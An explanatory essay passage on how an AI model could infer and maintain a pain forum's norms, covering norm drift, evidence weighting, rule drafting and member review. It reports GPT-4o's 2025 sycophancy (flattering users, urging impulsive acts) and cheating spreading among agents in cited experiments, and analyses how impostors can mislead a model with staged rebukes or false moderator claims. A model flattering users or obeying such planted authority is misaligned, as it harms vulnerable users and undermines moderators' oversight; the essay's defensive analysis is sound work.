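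Reported comments include many close calls, so agreement over all comments must be higher, but the close calls are where a model most needs guidance. Moderators also enforce some norms more strictly than others. In the Reddit data from 2016, they removed 26 per cent of comments that abused or criticised moderators but only 4 per cent of those that used misogynistic or vulgar slurs. A model trained on these removals might learn to treat insulting a moderator as much worse than using a misogynistic slur. And if the pain forum's moderators had joined in mocking opioid users, their decisions would reinforce the mockery.

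Filtering tackles harmful norms directly. Before the model sees the archive, someone removes the threads in which members mocked people for their medication or praised others for stopping it suddenly. The filter will make mistakes. It may delete a thread where a member insulted someone and five others told him to stop, even though that thread is evidence that the forum has a norm against insults. It may also remove harmless customs that look cruel to outsiders. In one group chat that Jacniacki and Bilski designed, for example, the norm is for students to answer bad exam results with a dark joke.

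Critics can object that filtering defeats the purpose of inference, because the forum wanted a model that follows its members' norms and somebody else has now decided which of those norms count. Gerard and Volkova make a similar argument about labels. Many communities that deal with sensitive subjects can't easily say what they regard as appropriate, and outside annotators who decide for them may misrepresent them or do harm. For example, an annotator who had never been in constant pain might well delete the forum's bleakest and most comforting threads.

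Defenders of filtering reply that an unfiltered archive isn't neutral either. The people whom the regulars mocked for taking opioids have mostly stopped posting, so a model that learns from the archive learns its norms mostly from those who drove them out. Whoever put the model on the forum is also responsible for what it posts. This reply is convincing for a narrow filter against serious harm, especially if members help write it and can see what it removes, but not for a filter that merely makes the forum more polite.

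The moderators could instead leave the archive alone and set fixed limits on what the model may do, whatever it learns from the threads. One limit might be that the model never shames anyone for taking prescribed medicine or encourages them to stop. Fixed limits are easier to inspect than a filter and don't erase evidence, but they cover only harms someone foresaw. A model can also obey a limit and still learn the contempt behind a norm. For example, it might never tell an opioid user to stop but answer her more coldly than anyone else.

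Writing a limit into the prompt doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had a written prohibition, and xAI said the old instructions had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances. The moderators should therefore test the model on threads where members openly break the limit and others applaud. They could also have a separate program check each draft against the limit without access to the thread's votes or replies, so that the applause can't influence the check.

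## Keeping up when norms change

Suppose the model starts answering the pain forum's night-time posts in June and does it well, but by December members are complaining about it. The membership may have changed. So many people who like swapping remedies have joined that members now welcome a magnesium tip and find the model's sympathy evasive. Or members may want what they always wanted, but the moderators' page is out of date. It allows advice in threads labelled "What helps", but the forum's new software has replaced labels with separate boards, so the model can't tell where the exception applies. Or the model may have changed, because its developer released a new version or because it keeps notes on past conversations, and it now suggests yoga when it offers sympathy.

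The moderators can find out which has happened if they saved some posts in June, along with replies that members approved at the time. They give the old posts to the model again and show the old replies to current members. If members now dislike the replies, the norm has changed. If members still like them but the model no longer writes anything similar, the model has changed. If neither has changed, the problem is probably the page, which worked for June's posts but doesn't work for December's.

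### Norms that moved and a norm that held

Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, tracked what 13 subreddits on politics, finance, science and gender rewarded between 2019 and 2023. To isolate each subreddit's taste for humour, they had a language model rewrite comments in five versions, from very serious to very humorous, keeping the content the same. A second model, trained on the subreddit's past votes, predicted how each version would score. Given two real comments, this model picked the more popular one about 74 per cent of the time. The researchers did the same for politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, formality and length.

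In r/republican and r/democrats, the predicted reward for humour and for supportive comments rose steeply around the 2020 presidential election and then declined until 2023. In 2021, people who disliked the culture of r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky share trading, founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new forum grew more supportive and less humorous, while the old one grew less supportive and more humorous, perhaps because the members who wanted a kinder forum had left. The timing can't show what caused these changes, since there was also a pandemic in 2020. Votes also reflect what members enjoy, which isn't always what they expect of one another.

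Park and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which norms would change. Norms that members felt strongly about but disagreed on before 2021 tended to change most afterwards. The prediction was weak, since strength of feeling and agreement together explained between 9 and 28 per cent of the variation, depending on the norm. Even so, the pain forum has reason to watch any norm that half its members defend fiercely and the other half ignore.

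Members don't all change at the same pace. In *No country for old members* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues used more than ten years of posts from two beer-discussion sites to compare each member's language with the community's. They tracked recurring expressions, such as whether members wrote "aroma" or just "S" for a beer's smell. New members first learned the local vocabulary, then helped to change it. They tended to stop adapting about a third of the way through their time on the site, whether they stayed for one year or ten. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a post on the linguist Adam Kilgarriff's blog, summarises the study.

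If the pain forum's members behave the same way, a model that gives the most weight to the longest-standing members will learn an older version of the forum's norms. But not all communities or members follow this pattern. *All Who Wander* (2015) found that people active in many communities didn't drift away from a community's language, and by one measure kept growing closer to it. *The Status Gradient of Trends in Social Media* (2016) found a similar rise and fall in the use of trending words in many communities, but in Reddit's gaming community people used such words most when they had just arrived. These studies also measured vocabulary, which is closer to "soft evening" than to the norm about advice, and people may keep using old words while accepting new norms.

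Some norms stay the same as members join and leave. Gürkan and Suchow (2022), in *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities*, studied r/truerateme, where people rate the attractiveness of faces on a scale the community defined. They fitted a statistical model to 173,331 ratings by 16,718 users. The model, which also used votes and moderators' warnings, estimated the consensus on each face, how close each user came to it, and how that changed with practice.

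Moderators commented on only about one in six ratings even when the error was large, but upvotes fell sharply as ratings departed from the consensus. Errors fell as users gained experience, with a correlation of −0.55. In r/rateme, a similar community that doesn't enforce a scale, ratings never converged. Users of r/truerateme whose first ratings fitted the norm tended to stay longer (a correlation of 0.38), so the improvement may have come partly from inaccurate raters leaving. Gürkan and Suchow asked how much observation, codes of conduct and moderation each help preserve a norm. Their results suggest that enforcement matters, but they couldn't separate the effect of users learning from the effect of inaccurate raters leaving, and they didn't measure the effect of the written scale on its own.

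### How often communities rewrite their rules

In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the rules of 5,225 subreddits from archived copies made between April 2018 and December 2023. On average, a community's rules stayed the same for 378 days. Over seven and a half months, *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) found that moderators edited fewer than 0.93 per cent of rules in a week, and that many edits changed only punctuation or capital letters.

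Communities also make larger revisions. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) followed 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and found 2,691 occasions when at least half the mix of rule types changed between consecutive archived copies. A language model sorted the rules into types and agreed with the majority of human coders only 67 per cent of the time, so some of these revisions may just be rewording. Rules against harassment and off-topic posts were the most stable relative to how common they were, and rules about enforcement changed most.

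Communities were more likely to adopt rules of every type as they grew. Moves to a heavier set of rules outnumbered moves to a lighter one by 1,160 to 796. A rules page that mostly grows will probably keep some rules that nobody enforces any more, and a model can't identify those rules from the page.

The opposite fault is having no rule for a new problem. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 made it easy to fill a forum with machine-written posts, which people writing earlier rules had no reason to address. *AI Rules?* (2024) compared 227,737 subreddits in 2023 and 2024 to see how many had responded, and rules on AI-generated content spread rapidly, according to research that Van Koevering and colleagues review. All these figures count edits, so they can't show how long a rules page had been wrong before somebody edited it.

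### How fast to forget old evidence

A newcomer that infers norms can track changes in them by giving old evidence less weight. In the earlier calculation, ten advice-free replies raised the probability of the no-advice norm from 0.2 to 0.96. Suppose the newcomer halves the weight of evidence every month. After m months, it raises the combined likelihood ratio of the ten replies to the power (1/2)^m before multiplying it by the prior odds of 0.25.

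| Age of the ten replies | Weight | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 99 | 0.96 |
| 1 month | 1/2 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 2 months | 1/4 | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| 3 months | 1/8 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 6 months | 1/64 | 1.07 | 0.21 |

Forgetting this fast lets the newcomer follow a real change. Suppose it reads ten replies a month for a year while the norm is in force, and then members abandon the norm. If it counts only whether replies contain advice and never forgets, it will need about 70 more replies, or seven months, to conclude that the norm is probably gone. With monthly halving, it will typically conclude this within a month.

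The drawback of discounting old evidence is that it loses norms that are stable but rarely tested. Suppose members object to photographs of surgical scars, but someone posts one only twice a year. An objection to one photograph, with a likelihood ratio of 25, raises the probability of that norm from 0.2 to 0.86. Six months later, when the next photograph is due, the probability has fallen back to 0.21. The advice norm avoids this problem because new replies keep replacing the old evidence.

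The newcomer could instead halve the weight of old evidence after every ten relevant posts, however long they take to arrive. Evidence about scar photographs would then last for years, while evidence about advice would fade in weeks.

A more principled method is to estimate how often norms change. Halving treats a three-month-old reply as if it had become hard to read, but the newcomer's doubt is whether the norm has changed since. Leibmann and colleagues found a median of seven rules per community. If a page changes about once a year, one rule at a time, each rule has roughly a 1 per cent chance of changing in a month. At that rate, the 0.96 for the advice norm falls only to 0.93 after three months. The true rate could be higher, because communities sometimes replace half their rules at once and norms can change without any edit to the page. But it would have to be very high to justify 0.31,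 so monthly halving suits a forum whose norms are changing rapidly better than a settled one.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, although its norm document, the Model Spec, still explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI completed the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

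OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

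The checks before release missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users who are asked what they like will tend to approve a model that has learned to please them. The pain forum would make the same mistake if it trained a model on upvotes and then used upvotes to test it.

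GPT-4o changed through a single round of training. A model can also change while its weights stay fixed if it keeps notes and reads them before each reply. OpenAI reports that user memory has sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company has no evidence of a broad effect. The cheating in Vaid's experiments spread through shared records within a few rounds of programming, so it is weak evidence of what would happen over months of conversation.

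On the forum, the process might begin when one member thanks the model for a tip. The model notes "members like tips about heat" and recommends a heated blanket to the next person. That person thanks it politely, and the model adds a second note that seems to confirm the first. It would be safer to record the event ("one member, who had asked, thanked the model for a tip about heat") and keep any conclusion separate, so that the moderators could delete a bad conclusion without losing the evidence.

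### When the model learns from its own posts

A model that posts every night will soon have its own replies in the archive. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the no-advice norm and leaves out advice for a few nights as a precaution. If it later counts ten of those replies as evidence, the probability rises to 0.96, although no member has done anything. Training on accepted replies has the same weakness. The method of Gerard and Volkova would label a new draft as typical because it resembles the model's old posts.

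The forum can prevent this part of the loop by marking the model's posts and leaving them out of the count. Members' reactions to those posts should still count. Indirect influence is harder to remove. If members who wake up to a page of the model's sympathetic replies start writing the same way, their posts will look like independent evidence even though the model influenced them.

Oldenburg and Tan's simulated agents created new norms through a loop like this. A language model might change the norms of a human forum in the same way, but this is conjecture, and research on people gives some reason to doubt it.

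Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, tested how far members of growing subreddits adopt the local language or bring in language from elsewhere. They compared three statistical models on text from people whose writing hadn't been used to fit the models. One model assumed that members adopt the community's language completely, one that they keep the language of their previous communities, and one that they mix the two. The mixture model predicted best, with an average perplexity (roughly, the number of words left as likely candidates) of 659, compared with 735 for complete adoption and 822 for no adoption. But the mixture and complete adoption models were within about 2 per cent of each other in six of the seven months tested, so most of the mixture model's lead over complete adoption came from one month.

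Newcomers therefore seem to adapt to a community much more than they change it. Koshy and colleagues also cite a study that found no significant change in the language of a few subreddits that gained a flood of users when Reddit added them to its default feed. A model might influence a community more than these newcomers did, though, because a single account could write the first reply in every thread after midnight, always in the same manner, and members tend to follow the first reply. The moderators could test for an effect by switching the model off on randomly chosen nights and comparing how members write to one another in threads with and without it.

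### Maintaining a document

Every version of the moderators' page should have a date, and each rule should link to the thread that prompted it so that later moderators can check whether the reason still holds. A yearly review would roughly match how often subreddits change their rules. Moderators should review the page sooner after a surge of new members, a change in the forum's software, or a run of removals that no rule on the page explains. They should look for rules to delete as well as add.

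A new rule also needs time before anyone judges it. Leibmann and colleagues examined 6,645 occasions when a subreddit added rules. The negative share of public comments about how the community was run fell by 0.77 percentage points immediately afterwards, but the improvement was gone after about six months. A moderator who asks members about a new rule in its first two weeks may mostly be measuring how pleased they are that someone acted.

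### Maintaining an inferred norm

For inferred norms, the forum needs an alarm that goes off when conduct changes. If the advice norm holds, about 5 per cent of replies to people who haven't asked for advice give it anyway. If ten such replies come from separate threads, four or more would give advice by chance in about one batch in a thousand. The alarm doesn't show why conduct changed. Members may have dropped the norm, they may be breaking a norm they still hold, or a few accounts may be trying to shift it. The moderators should look at reactions and ask some regulars before they let the model adapt.

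They also need a set of test posts that the model never sees in its prompt, notes or training data. It should include rare cases such as the scar photograph and the man with the numb groin, because everyday use won't reveal that the model has stopped following the norms for them. The moderators run the test whenever the prompt, the notes or the underlying model changes. Members have to review the approved answers from time to time, or the moderators will be testing the model against norms the forum has given up.

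A fixed test can still miss a fault nobody anticipated, as OpenAI's did. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. The forum could let two or three regulars read a week of the model's drafts and veto an update that feels wrong.

Rolling back to an earlier version works only if somebody has kept one. The moderators should save dated copies of the prompt and notes, and change one thing at a time. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial on its own, which made the combined fault harder to foresee. When it appeared, the company edited the system prompt on the Sunday night to limit the harm, then spent about a day restoring the old model. A small forum can copy the quick fix by adding a written rule to the prompt, but it may not be able to restore the old model if the developer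 has retired it. If the members themselves have changed, the June version will be worse than the current one.

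## People who pose as members

The forum's conduct may also change because of people who only pretend to belong. Suppose the supplement seller's accounts have passed for ordinary members for months. The seller wants the model to stop pointing out that some supplements interact with prescribed medicine, so he tries to convince it that the forum has a norm against such warnings, though no real member holds this norm.

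A model that infers norms is vulnerable to impostors because it learns from whoever posts. An impostor can claim that a made-up norm exists, act as though it did, or react to other people's posts as though they had broken it. Staged reactions do the most damage, especially to a newcomer that has learned to trust sanctions more than conduct. Votes are no safer, and Gerard and Volkova worry most about coordinated voting in communities that have weak checks against manipulation or that leave power with a few people.

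The seller can't edit the moderators' page, but he can post that he is a moderator and that the page has changed or doesn't apply to him. If the model believes him, one lie achieves what would otherwise take several staged incidents. The lie is also easier to expose, because the moderators know whether they changed the page, while nobody can be as sure what the members expect of one another.

Two of the main tests of norm inference, NormGym and the debates run by Wynn and colleagues, had no impostors, so a model could safely treat every sanction it saw as genuine.

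### Two staged rebukes

Suppose the newcomer gives the false norm the same prior probability as the advice norm, 0.2. It warns two members about a supplement, and each time an account that appears to belong to a member rebukes it. At the earlier rates, each rebuke has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.02, or 25. Together, the two rebukes multiply the odds by 625, from 0.25 to 156, which raises the probability to 0.99.

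A newcomer that suspects one person of writing both rebukes can count them as one. The odds that the norm exists then rise only to 6.25, a probability of 0.86. That is still high for a norm nobody holds, because the newcomer gives the remaining rebuke full weight.

It can instead include staging in the calculation. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an impostor controls the reaction to any given post, and that an impostor always delivers a rebuke. Then:

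P(rebuke | N) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6

P(rebuke | ¬N) = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.216

The ratio for one rebuke falls from 25 to 2.78. It falls so far because members hardly ever rebuke anyone when no norm exists, so even with a small risk of staging, most of the rebukes the newcomer would see in that case would be staged. A 1 per cent risk would already cut the ratio to 17.

This version assumes that an impostor decides separately for each post whether to stage a rebuke. If one person is running a campaign, he will stage both rebukes or neither. The probability of seeing both is then 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2) if the norm exists and about 0.2 (0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2) if it doesn't.

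| How the newcomer treats the two rebukes | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the false norm |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine, separate reactions | 625 | 0.99 |
| One source | 25 | 0.86 |
| A 20% risk of staging for each rebuke | 7.7 | 0.66 |
| A 20% risk that one person stages both | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Under the last assumption, a third rebuke would lower the probability to 0.27. Real members let half of all violations pass, so a rebuke for every violation suggests a campaign more than it suggests a norm.

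The archive can help too. If the newcomer believed both rebukes but then found three old threads in which regulars gave similar warnings and nobody minded, its belief in the norm would fall from 0.99 to 0.04. It is therefore hard to establish a false norm that contradicts something members do openly every week, and easier if the norm concerns something that seldom comes up.

Suspicion also slows the newcomer's learning of real norms, because it can't limit its suspicion to false ones. Suppose members rebuke every other piece of unrequested advice, and the newcomer is learning this real norm from its own mistakes. If it trusts every reaction, it will be more than 95 per cent sure of the norm within four tips. If it assumes each rebuke has a 20 per cent chance of being staged, it will need more than 20 tips to be that sure, each given to somebody in pain who didn't ask for it.

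### How many people it takes to change a convention

The seller might try to change the members' conduct as well as the model's beliefs. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a determined minority has to be to change a group's conduct in a simple game. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random, and both players in a pair named a pictured face at the same time. They earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know how large the group was.

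Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the total, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other players switched. In one matched pair, the group where the new name caught on had just one more confederate than the group where it didn't.

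The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so the threshold for this game probably lies between them. Ten groups are too few to locate it more precisely, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent isn't a universal figure. They compared the results with a mathematical model in which players choose the name that has worked best over roughly their last 12 rounds. In that model, the threshold rises if players remember more rounds, and rises slightly if they are attached to the old name.

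Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a similar game with letters instead of names. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each group had 24 agents, or 48 for one of the four models, and each agent's prompt contained only its last few rounds. The groups began in full agreement on a letter, and the researchers then added agents that always chose a different one.

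The threshold ranged from 2 per cent with Llama-3-70B (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, a majority, with Llama-2-70B. It depended heavily on which letter the group was using, because groups tended to develop a favourite even when single agents had no initial preference, and a favourite was harder to overturn. Groups running on Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

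All four models are now far behind the best, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulations with language models as still unreliable, and reviews other research in which the threshold depends on the make-up of the population and on how its members meet. The more durable finding is that a group of models can be much easier to push in one direction than in the other. A chat model that already tends to give advice may be easily persuaded that a forum welcomes remedies. This is a conjecture, because the participants in these experiments had no reason to care which letter won.

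The moderators can't use these thresholds to work out how many false accounts could deceive a newcomer. Once most players had switched, the new name was the convention, and an observer who reported it would have been right. But the seller can deceive a newcomer without changing the forum. His two rebukes have the same effect on a trusting newcomer whether the forum has 20 members or 20,000, because the effect depends on his share of the evidence the newcomer sees, not his share of the membership. The newcomer does have one advantage over the players, because it can read years of threads before it decides.

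Small groups do try to steer real communities. Centola and colleagues cite research arguing that China's government gave people, known as the "50 Cent Party", incentives to join communities on platforms such as Weibo anonymously and turn the conversation towards national pride and away from grievances. An operation like that used to need a person behind each account. A language model can now write for many accounts in different voices, so one person may control ten members who seem to agree. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could also exploit tipping points to influence which norms emerge among AI agents.

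### Claims of rank

OpenAI's Model Spec deals with claims of authority that a model can't check by basing an instruction's authority on where it comes from. A member's post has a user's authority at most, whoever its author claims to be, so it can't change the rules that the moderators put in the prompt. In the 2025 versions of the Spec, quoted or attached text had no authority by default. The forum's software can apply this default to old threads by passing them to the model as quoted material.

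The October 2026 revision left this chain of command fundamentally unchanged, according to Mowshowitz, but changed the list of risks. The list from a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) included harm from the instructions of users and developers, and the new one adds manipulation by third parties. This addition suits a forum, where the model answers one member but reads posts from all of them.

Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the way of responding that would be best overall. This is a reason to doubt anyone who posts that the advice rule no longer holds, since a real moderator would normally edit the page. Anthropic also says that when another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to grant, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody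 gave approval, not as the approval itself. The forum could apply the same standard to "the moderators said it was fine".

Anthropic wants Claude to examine requests to unlock a behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. If a user who says she is a nurse asks the model to stop suggesting heat pads, it can agree without checking her claim, but the claim matters if she tells it to start recommending treatments. OpenAI's levels of authority often lead to the same result, because any user may ask the model not to give them suggestions, while only the moderators can lift a ban they have set.

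The two requests deserve different treatment because wrongly granting one can do more harm than wrongly granting the other. Let h be the harm from acting on a false claim, and b the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting on the claim is better if its probability exceeds h / (h + b). Suppose that wrongly recommending a treatment is 20 times as bad as wrongly withholding one. A claim that lifts the ban then needs a probability above 20/21, or about 0.95, while a claim that tightens it needs a probability above only 1/21, or about 0.05.

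But saying less isn't always the cautious choice. The seller's false norm would make the model quieter, and somebody could be hurt for lack of a warning. If a missing warning is 20 times as bad as an unwelcome one, the newcomer should go quiet only if it is at least 95 per cent sure of the norm. In the table, only the newcomer that believed both rebukes is that sure. The moderators should therefore base the standard of proof on how much harm a mistake would do, not on whether the model would say more or less.

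### Defences and who pays for them

Rules about authority stop members' posts from overriding the moderators' page, but they don't protect norms that the page leaves out, because the posts are the evidence for those norms.

Verified roles help with both problems. The forum's software can list the moderators' accounts in a part of the prompt that no post can alter. If the model can rule out staging, a moderator's rebuke keeps its full ratio of 25. The ratios for three rebukes from unknown accounts, each with a 20 per cent risk of being staged, multiply to only 21. Relying on roles gives ordinary members less influence, and moderators don't always share their views.

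The forum could verify everyone's identity, but many members of a pain forum have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone who takes opioids may not want her employer to find out. Requiring proof of identity would drive out the people with the most to lose, and the model would then learn the norms of those who remained.

Length of membership is a less intrusive test. Suppose the newcomer puts the risk of staging at 2 per cent for accounts more than a year old and 20 per cent for the rest. A rebuke from an established member then has a ratio of about 13, and one from a recent member has a ratio of 2.8. An impostor can still wait out the year. Someone who has just developed chronic pain and joined for help counts for much less than a regular, although the model will be answering her too. The test also favours older customs, since longstanding members tend to stop adapting to new ones.

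Requiring independent sources keeps the newcomer from overcounting members who copy one another, and it also makes objections harder to stage. Differences in writing style are weak evidence of independence because one program can now write in many styles. A member's history is better evidence, especially if she has often disagreed with the others who object. The requirement also discounts objections from close friends who honestly agree and from the handful of people who post at four in the morning. It could delay the newcomer by years in learning a rarely tested norm, such as the one about photographs of surgical scars.

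Before adopting a change that could do serious harm, the model should ask a moderator. It would send the moderators the threads that raised the doubt and keep giving its warnings about supplements until they answered. On a forum that wants the model mainly for the hours when few people are awake, the answer may not come until morning. A genuine change in the members' norms would also reach the model later, and the moderators could block one they disliked. Such requests would have to be rare, or the moderators would soon approve them without reading them. For something as minor as signing off with "soft evening", the model can copy the members without asking.

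## Combining written rules with inferred norms, and testing the result

Under this arrangement, the model asks about serious matters and copies what members do in trivial ones. The moderators can extend it to every norm on the forum by sorting norms into three layers. The first contains fixed limits, such as sending people in medical danger to hospital and never shaming anyone for taking prescribed medicine. The second contains the community's written rules, including the advice rule and its exceptions. The third contains conventions that the model infers from threads. The model follows each layer only where the layers above it don't cover the situation.

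Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar order among people in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. American religious groups set many norms for their members and may shun someone for dressing immodestly, but they may not physically abuse children, whatever they believe.

It isn't always clear whether a layer settles a case. When the advice rule leaves a post like "I'm out of ideas" undecided, the model can use old threads to interpret the rule without overruling it. However, an interpretation can also leave a rule with almost nothing to forbid. If the supplement seller's accounts treat every sad post as a request for remedies, a model that adopts their reading will never withhold advice again. The model should refer any such reading to the moderators.

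### Three cases on the forum

Suppose members write two or three short lines without capital letters. Neither the limits nor the page covers length or capitals, so the model copies the style. If it has misjudged the style, its replies will only look a little odd. The model sets the convention aside when the man with the numb groin posts, because telling him to go to hospital may take more than three short lines.

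Suppose the page requires a warning at the top of any post that mentions medication, but hardly anyone has added one for two years and nobody objects. The model should still add the warning to its own posts, without correcting anyone else. It should also send the moderators the evidence, for example that 197 of the last 200 such posts had no warning and drew no complaint, so that they can delete the rule or start enforcing it. If the model could drop the rule by itself, a few accounts could repeal any rule by ignoring it. But until the moderators answer, the model will seem overly formal, and new members who copy it may revive a rule that nobody wanted. Such cases are probably common, since Kim and colleagues found in a study of 97 subreddits that official rules didn't, on average, help ChatGPT predict removals.

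In the last case, regulars mock people who take opioids. The threads contain plenty of evidence for this norm, but a fixed limit forbids such mockery, so the model answers an opioid user as it would answer anyone else.

A norm can also do harm without being cruel. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, studied five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use, which have a norm against prescriptive guidance much like the pain forum's. GPT-4 broke it in 35 per cent of its replies. Reviewers with clinical knowledge found that replies could also follow the norms and still validate a distressed person too much or too little. GPT-4 is an old model, so the 35 per cent figure is out of date, but a newer model that follows norms more faithfully could still get validation wrong. The moderators therefore need to review replies that follow the norms as well as those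 that break them.

### Drafting a rule from the evidence

An important inferred convention should be added to the written rules, where members can see it and argue with it. The model drafts the rule and attaches the threads it drew on, including some where the norm didn't apply. Members then accept, amend or reject the draft. For example, the model might propose "Don't post photographs of surgical scars" after objections in two threads, and members might add "unless the title warns people", an exception the model couldn't have inferred from either thread.

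Members need to check the draft because models often write habits into it as rules, as Wynn and colleagues found. A draft for the pain forum could easily require the phrase "soft evening".

People can also do the drafting. For part of their inventory, Mittal and colleagues compared a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one for each of ten posts per subreddit. Two coders listed what might explain each difference, and a third, more expert coder reviewed their lists. The moderators could do this with 50 of their own posts. Goyal and colleagues recommend adding examples of good contributions to a rules page, since rules mostly tell people what to avoid.

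*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) automates the drafting. A language model reads pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other, and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "prefer the reply that suggests no remedy". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and either votes for one of the replies or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program discards principles that produce more incorrect votes than correct ones, and those that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few. On the forum, the 10 per cent cut-off would delete the norm about scar photographs, so the moderators would have to lower the cut-off or add rare norms by hand.

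The researchers tested the lists by giving them to a model and counting how often it picked the reply that people had preferred. In one test they reversed people's choices, so that the model's defaults would favour the wrong reply. Agreement rose from 34 per cent without a list to 61 per cent with one. That is a real gain for a community whose norms oppose the model's defaults, but random guessing would score 50 per cent.

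A list that predicts choices may not contain the reasons for them. Findeis and colleagues note that several different lists can fit the same data, and that some of theirs told the model to prefer wordy or redundant answers, which the people who made the choices probably never intended. Records of removals may not contain the reasons either. Kim and colleagues scored short phrases by how strongly they predicted removal in each subreddit. "Do you speak english" scored 0.94 in r/politics and 0.59 on average elsewhere, because users in r/politics wrote it to accuse one another of being Russian spies. Moderators can use the score to find a practice like this, but someone still has to work out the rule behind the removals.

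Even an accurate list of principles leaves open what to do when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same principles in different ways. A model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles only 73 per cent of the time. Different models agreed on which reply a given principle favoured 73 per cent of the time, while a model agreed with itself 81 per cent of the time. When the researchers filtered out weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones using examples of their successes and failures, agreement between the model and the majority vote rose to 78 per cent, but accuracy in predicting people's choices rose only from 64.5 to 65.5 per cent. This is one more reason for the moderators to rank their rules and attach examples.

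### Letting members amend it

*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a system in which a community revises its policies by arguing about cases. A member writes a case, marks whether the current policy allows it, and votes on whether the community should allow it. If the majority vote conflicts with the policy, or the policy is ambiguous, an alert suggests an edit. On the pain forum, a case might read, "A member writes that she is out of ideas, and the model asks whether she wants suggestions." Members could agree on that case without agreeing on what counts as asking.

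The researchers tested the system for three days in two university classes that were writing policies on the use of generative AI. They randomly assigned students to the full system or a version without the case features or AI writing help. In the larger class, 14 of 19 policies written with the full system won majority support, compared with 7 of 31 written without it. In the smaller class, the figures were 8 of 11 and 7 of 19, so the main benefit there was fewer failed proposals rather than more popular policies. Outside raters found no significant difference in quality. Both instructors, who were also among the researchers, had to combine the students' policies before using them. The test can't separate the effect of the cases from that of the AI help.

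*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea directly to a model's instructions. Members of a server on the chat platform Discord propose what a bot should do, test it on cases, and deploy it once they agree. The system generates cases to expose vague or overly narrow wording and side effects on the community. Most of the 90 participants in a comparison found that these cases revealed more ways to improve the instructions than ordinary test cases did.

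Over five days, 31 people on six servers deployed 69 tasks and saved 800 test cases. They rated the bot 6.1 out of 7 for how well it reflected their community's needs, norms and culture. But only people who had designed the bot rated it, and on the largest server they were just 6 of the 429 members. A better test would ask the other 423 members how well the bot reflects their community.

Some groups don't want written rules. Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Group Rules with AI*, interviewed 20 people in India who run WhatsApp groups and showed them a mock-up of a chatbot that reads a group's messages and drafts rules for the administrator to accept, edit or delete. Administrators of large, formal groups thought it would be useful. Those who ran groups of friends or family often found such rules out of place, and one expected his friends to mock him for posting any.

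Many of the administrators also thought they needed members' consent before letting an AI system read the group's messages, and almost all opposed sharing messages about health. They were reacting to a mock-up, so their behaviour with a real tool might differ. Still, nearly every post on the pain forum is about health, so its moderators have a strong reason to ask members first.

Writing norms for a machine to apply also carries risks. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that moderators who stop applying rules themselves may lose the expertise that helps them revise those rules. They may also reword the rules so the model doesn't misread them, which would let the limits of current software shape the community's norms. The pain forum's moderators could reduce these risks by deciding a random sample of cases each month before seeing the model's decisions.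 They could also keep the members' wording as the official text and store any version reworded for the model separately.

### Model Specification Institutions

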